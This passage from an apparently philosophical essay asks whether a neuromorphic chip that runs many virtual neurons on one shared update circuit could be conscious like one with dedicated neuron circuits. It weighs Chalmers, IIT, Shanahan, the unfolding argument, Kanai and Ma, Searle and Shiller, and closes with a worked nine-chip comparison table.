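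He demands reliable causation in response to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that almost any object implements almost any computation under a suitable interpretation. Someone could match the states of a wall to one recorded run of the ring, but not to what the ring would have done from its other starting states.

The shared ring passes this test. Each neuron's word in memory is a distinct region. By the end of a tick, the circuit has cleared the buffer it will write to next, so a neuron has just fired if and only if either of its two spike bits is 1. If an experimenter puts any of the sixteen patterns into the buffer that the circuit is about to read, then one tick later the memory holds the same pattern shifted by one place. Chalmers's definition does not limit how long a transition takes or what path the influence follows. He notes that when a Turing machine writes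 a symbol and moves its head, an analyst can count this as one transition or two, and he thinks the choice matters little. By the same reasoning, four micro steps can count as one transition.

At a finer level the rings differ, because the shared ring also implements a computation with a counter and a working register. Chalmers accepts that one object can implement many computations, but he holds that the relevant level is any that is fine enough to determine how the system behaves. In a brain, this is probably the level of neurons or a coarser one. The counter and the register lie below that level. IIT's proponents can object to using behaviour to choose the level at which to look for experience, since experience is not a kind of behaviour.

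In Chalmers's thought experiment, tiny demons replace the neurons of a brain, each doing the work of one neuron. One demon then takes over its neighbour's job as well, and the merging continues until a single demon does everything. In a later version, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995), the workers keep written records of the state of every component as they double up on tasks. A core with virtual neurons has almost exactly this design, with the update circuit as the worker and the rows of memory as the records. Chalmers expects the brain's experiences to survive the merging and to belong to the whole system, not to the worker, which only makes the records affect one another in the right way.

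If Chalmers is right, time-multiplexing does not matter to consciousness. Extending this conclusion from analog to digital chips requires a separate premise, that experience does not depend on the exact values of continuous quantities. He argues that noise in the brain would drown out such small differences. A digital simulation may not do exactly what the brain did, but it does something the brain might have done with slightly different noise.

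In *The causal topography of cognition* (2012), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replied to Chalmers that a computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. This objection applies equally to both digital rings, so it gives no reason to prefer dedicated circuits to shared ones.

### Moving neurons to a shared circuit one at a time

Chalmers supports his claim that experience is an organisational invariant with an argument about gradual replacement. In his version, surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips one by one. The same reasoning works for circuits if the network is large enough to be conscious and to have beliefs about its experiences:

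1. Start with a conscious system of dedicated neurons, and move its neurons onto a shared circuit one at a time without changing any spikes.
2. Suppose that the system is no longer conscious when all its neurons share the circuit. Its consciousness must then have vanished at a single step or faded over many.
3. If it vanished at a single step, moving one neuron wiped out a whole field of experience. No known law of nature contains such a jump.
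4. If it faded, some system along the way had faint experiences but sincerely described them as vivid.
5. Both possibilities are implausible, so the system with the shared circuit is probably still conscious.

Chalmers argues that fading is implausible by imagining Joe, a man halfway through the replacement, at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown, and he complains about noise he hears as a distant rumble. His reasoning works perfectly, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. People sometimes misjudge their experience, as in blindness denial, but then something has gone wrong with how they form beliefs.

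Searle suggested that the patient might instead realise in horror that they are going blind, while hearing themselves say, without any control over it, that they see a red object. Chalmers replied that the horror would have to show up somewhere in the patient's processing. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, so no part of the system could hold the new belief.

A companion argument deals with experiences that change without disappearing. If the system with dedicated circuits saw red and the system with the shared circuit saw blue, the series between them would contain two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines installing both versions of the differing part in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue and back, but the person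 would notice nothing, because their thoughts and behavior would stay the same. A chip designer could build this arrangement with a selector that controls whether the dedicated circuits or the shared circuit writes the result to memory, and the selector could switch every millisecond.

Chalmers offers these arguments to make his conclusion plausible, not to prove it. They also depend on the subject being conscious and rational, which the four-neuron ring is not.

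According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that anyone could replace a brain's neurons with chips. A neuron's electrical role depends on its chemistry, its metabolism and its constant changes to itself, so a chip that took over the role would have to share much of the biology. This is a serious objection to replacing neurons with a chip, but it does not affect the replacement of one digital chip with another, since designers already know how to keep the spikes the same. But the argument for digital chips has to start from a conscious chip, and nobody knows whether a chip with dedicated neurons is conscious.

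#### Shanahan's version against IIT

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan directed the replacement argument at IIT, which makes consciousness depend on physical feedback loops. Replacing each neuron with a silicon one in the same place would leave the brain's loops intact. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, therefore imagined tiny robots in the brain that send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which does the neuron's work and sends back its output. Once the computer simulates two connected neurons, it simulates their connection too, so the loops gradually move out of the head and into one machine, much as they do when neurons move onto a shared circuit.

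Shanahan expects IIT's proponents to say that consciousness fades, but under the theory's current rules it could also vanish suddenly. Suppose an engineer moves the ring's neurons onto a shared circuit in the order A, B, C, D. With A and B on the circuit, all four connections survive, and φs stays at 2 in the 2023 version of IIT. When C joins them, the loop breaks and φs drops to 0. If each neuron must also be irreducible by itself, the drop comes one neuron earlier. These values are inferred from the published rules. A sudden loss is less of a problem for IIT than Chalmers supposes, because on this theory a set of units either has the highest φs among the sets that overlap it or is not conscious.

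Shanahan also imagines that the procedure turns Tononi into a simulated twin without Tononi knowing. The twin still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When someone shows him a scan of his own head, he must distrust the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Since the twin works as Tononi does, he will not deny his own consciousness any more than Tononi would.

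In another scenario, someone tortures the twin and then switches Tononi's biological neurons back on. Under IIT, the twin felt nothing. Shanahan offers Tononi 10,000 dollars to go through it again, with the memory wiped before the switch back, and bets that nobody would accept. He may be right, but refusing would make sense for anyone who thought there was even a small chance that IIT is wrong. A refusal would therefore be better evidence of how confident people are in IIT than of whether the twin felt anything.

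Self-knowledge poses a more difficult problem for IIT. Tononi's brain has a high Φ, but he did not have to calculate it to know that he is conscious. Shanahan points out that Φ plays no part in the events that lead Tononi to say he is conscious, and that the same chain of events leads his twin to say so too. Shanahan contrasts both with an imaginary machine that scans itself and calculates its own Φ. If engineers replaced its parts with digital ones, it would correctly report that it was no longer conscious.

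IIT's proponents accept that the reports would match. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi separate what a system does from what it is, and hold that even complex human behaviour could come from a system that experiences nothing. The twin's sincerity would then not prove that he is conscious. IIT's proponents could add that a conscious whole causes the claim in Tononi, while many small parts together cause it in the twin, since they deny that a computer simulating a brain exists as one entity. This answers the objection that consciousness does nothing in Tononi's case, but it does not explain how he could tell from the inside that he is not the twin.

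Shanahan thinks that measures of integration can be useful in science if their supporters drop the claim that these measures capture what consciousness is. He does not aim to establish functionalism or to reject IIT outright.

### Whether an experiment could tell the difference

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published the unfolding argument in 2019. They aimed it at IIT and at every other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure:

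1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects report or do in response to a stimulus.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same responses.
3. If a theory treats the first network as conscious and the second as unconscious, the responses are the same in both cases and cannot support that verdict.
4. Such a theory is therefore either false, if the reports of both networks are trustworthy, or beyond any experimental test.

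Unfolding does the opposite of time-multiplexing and gives a neuron new hardware on every tick. It also needs much more hardware. Copying one second of activity on a 256-neuron core with a one-millisecond tick would take 256,000 neurons.

The unfolding argument applies to the shared and dedicated rings without any unfolding, because they already give the same responses. An experiment that records only responses therefore could not support either IIT's claim that the rings differ in consciousness or the claim that they don't. The argument leaves open which ring, if either, is conscious.

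Albantakis and Tononi accept that behaviour doesn't require feedback. They cite a 1960s theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, according to which systems without feedback can in general perform any computation, though not always in practice. They disagree about where evidence for a theory of consciousness should come from. They give the example of a person looking at a single dot on a blank screen. A camera can also find the dot and point at it, but the person experiences an extended space, with countless places that touch, overlap or contain one another. In their view, a good theory should explain this structure, and if a system's causal structure accounts for every aspect of it, they would require nothing more of the system. Researchers would then extend the theory from people to machines by inference to a good enough explanation, without testing each machine's responses.

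This reply works only if IIT explains experience better than its rivals do. The verdict on the rings still depends on that extension, because neither ring can report what its space is like.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and the philosopher Shuqin Ma reply by treating two systems as equivalent only if every relevant intervention on one, and every reading of its internal parts, has a counterpart in the other. They illustrate this with a machine that has an input u and two stored bits, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of u and the old x is 1, and 0 otherwise.

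With feedback, a single register holds y throughout, and clamping it changes everything that follows. In the unfolded copy, a different component holds y at each step, so clamping y requires clamping all of those components together. The two systems produce the same outputs but have different internal structures. Kanai and Ma conclude that unfolding counts against theories based only on inputs and outputs.

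Their test makes the two rings look more alike. In both, B has one place on the chip that lasts from tick to tick, and if an experimenter holds B's spike bits at 1, C fires on every later tick. But breaking an adder disables one neuron in the dedicated ring and all four in the shared ring. Whether the rings are equivalent therefore depends on whether breaking an adder counts as a relevant intervention. Breaking one would show that the machines differ, which nobody disputes, but not that the difference affects experience.

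### Who decides what the units are

Kanai and Ma call their position intrinsic computational functionalism. They agree with IIT that the structure behind consciousness must belong to the system itself and cannot depend on an observer's labels. They argue that IIT's own treatment of computers breaks this rule:

1. The structure relevant to consciousness has to be intrinsic to the system.
2. Calculations of integrated information for computers start by classifying the system as a computer and taking its hardware elements as the units.
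3. That choice comes from outside. Seen from within, a unit might be a combination of several elements.
4. A simulation's own states could therefore be real units, even if no piece of hardware corresponds to them.

They also leave out IIT's principle that a system can be conscious at only one grain. Without that principle, a system could be conscious at the grain of virtual neurons whether or not it was conscious at the grain of gates.

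The ring's φs depends on which units are used to describe it. Instead of A, B, C and D, an analyst could use A, B, C and P, where P is 1 if an odd number of the four neurons are firing. This description loses no information, because A, B, C and P together determine whether D is firing. A pattern rotating around the ring keeps the same number of spikes, so P never changes. P influences A, since A copies D, but none of the other units influences P. The ring has a φs of 0 in this description, while the usual description gives 2 in the 2023 version, even though the silicon and its behaviour are the same.

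Kanai and Ma are only partly right about IIT, though, because its proponents also consider units coarser than hardware elements, as they did for the 117-unit computer. The two sides disagree about which coarser units are allowed. IIT requires units to be made of separate sets of parts, which rules out both P, because it overlaps the neurons, and neurons that share an update circuit. Kanai and Ma allow units that combine the same elements in different ways, and think IIT could in principle be calculated over such units too.

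Their alternative requires that a unit's states make a physical difference to what happens next, that they respond lawfully to interventions, and that the units' present states, together with any input and intervention, determine their next states. The shared ring's spikes meet this last condition from the end of one tick to the end of the next. They fail it from one micro step to the next, because what happens then also depends on the counter. The tick is therefore a natural grain for the shared ring, but several grains can meet the conditions at once, and Kanai and Ma offer no rule for choosing between them.

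Their main result is that if consciousness depends on intrinsic causal-computational organisation, then two systems with the same organisation have the same conscious properties. They do not claim that ordinary digital computers have a brain's organisation. They ask critics of virtual neurons to name the missing structure and explain why it matters. IIT's proponents can name separate hardware for each unit, which they require, but it is harder to explain why experience should need it.

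### Serial machines, interleaved networks and parts with powers of their own

A single update circuit works serially, while dedicated neurons work in parallel. In two articles in the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American*, Searle and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland debated whether this difference matters. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any of them. Some critics replied that a brain-like parallel network would be different. Searle imagined a gym full of people, each doing the job of one part of such a network, and claimed that nobody in it would understand Chinese either. He added that a serial machine can compute anything a parallel machine can.

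Defenders of virtual neurons can use the same premise, that a serial circuit can perform the same computation as a parallel one, to reach the opposite conclusion. If computation is enough for consciousness, the serial circuit loses nothing. Searle denies that computation is enough. Cuda (1985), an earlier discussion of neuron replacement, quotes his complaint that a simulation of neuron firings leaves out the brain's causal properties. For Searle, moving from a serial to a parallel machine adds nothing relevant, so he has no reason to treat the two rings differently.

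The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the way a machine gets from input to output matters, but they expected more from parallel, brain-like designs than from machines that follow rules one at a time. Much of the advantage they saw was practical, since a parallel network handles many signals at once and keeps working when some parts fail. A shared neuron circuit makes up for working serially by running fast, but it tolerates faults less well, because a broken one silences every neuron it serves. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* makes the related point that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions but cannot use the same methods. Whether the two rings use the same method depends on whether the order of updates within a tick is part of the method.

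A shared circuit can also serve unrelated networks. An engineer could store two separate rings in one memory and have the circuit alternate between them. The philosopher Derek Shiller, who co-wrote that framework, asks in another paper whether the experiences of interleaved computations would merge or stay separate. Chalmers holds that two computational systems in the same physical space have separate experiences, and this would apply to the two rings because neither ring's spikes affect the other. Shiller also asks whether an experience would stretch, or stop, if someone paused the computation for a thousand years. That question applies to both digital rings, but not to leaky analog neurons, which nobody can simply pause.

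In a 2024 paper on functionalism and digital consciousness, Shiller proposed that the right organisation is not enough if the parts are too scattered or too passive. Under his three conditions, the things that play functional roles should relate straightforwardly to the system's material parts, play those roles through their own causal powers, and persist over time.

The shared ring seems to meet only some of these conditions. Each virtual neuron is a compact entry in memory and lasts from tick to tick, but the update circuit does all the adding, halving and comparing, so the entry seems to lack causal powers of its own. Someone could treat the entry and the circuit together as the neuron, but all four neurons would then overlap. Each dedicated neuron has its own adder and comparator and meets all three conditions. A functionalist who accepts the conditions could therefore distinguish the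 two rings without accepting IIT. Shiller wrote mainly about current neural network models on digital computers, so applying the conditions to neuron circuits is an inference.

### From one neuron per circuit to 256

The following test, which does not come from the literature, uses nine digital chips that all run the same network of 256 neurons. Each circuit serves one neuron on the first chip, two on the second, four on the third, and so on up to 256 on the ninth. All nine chips produce the same spikes and have a tick of one millisecond. Where along the series, if anywhere, would experience change?

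The table shows how many connections remain under IIT's rule that a circuit can belong to only one neuron. One network is a ring of 256 neurons, with neighbours sharing circuits. In the other, every neuron sends spikes to all the others. The numbers are calculated from the published rules, assuming that the chips make no errors.

| Neurons per circuit | Circuits | Ring: connections that survive, of 256 | Ring: φs in the 2023 version | Fully connected network: connections that survive, of 65,280 |
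|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 2 | 65,280 |
| 2 | 128 | 256 | 2 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 64 | 128 | 0 | 16,512 |
| 8 | 32 | 64 | 0 | 8,384 |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 0 | 4,320 |
| 32 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 2,288 |
| 64 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1,272 |
| 128 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 764 |
| 256 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 510 |

The ring's integrated information drops to zero in one step, between two and four neurons per circuit. The fully connected network loses connections gradually, and on the last chip the neuron that owns the circuit still influences each of the others and is influenced by them. The network's φs might therefore stay above zero throughout, though nobody has calculated it. If each neuron must also be irreducible by itself, the ring scores zero from the second chip onwards, and the fully connected network has at most one unit per circuit. Under the 2026 revision, the error-free ring has a φs of 0 on every chip, so sharing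 circuits cannot lower it.

Chalmers would expect no change across the series, since all nine chips implement the same pattern of dependencies among 256 separately stored states. Kanai and Ma could agree if the neurons over one tick are the right units. Shiller's conditions first become a problem at the second chip, where neurons begin to depend on a shared circuit. Under Bennett's Chord postulate, the ingredients of an experience have to be active at the same instant, so the change comes when there are fewer circuits than neurons that must be active together. An experience that needed 20 neurons active at once could occur with 32 circuits but not with 16.

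A network of 256 neurons has no opinions about its experience, so Chalmers's argument applies only to a much larger network built in the same nine ways. Each chip has half as many circuits as the one before it, but engineers could remove the circuits one at a time. IIT's proponents would then have to accept that some networks lose consciousness suddenly and others gradually, even though the networks' reports never change.

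They would also have to accept that the loss depends on which neurons share a circuit, as it did for the ring on two cores. Regrouping the neurons changes only their assignment to rows of memory and leaves the silicon and the spikes the same. A functionalist will find it hard to believe that this assignment could determine whether there is anyone to have an experience. IIT's proponents can answer that the assignment changes the causal structure because it determines which hardware each spike passes through.
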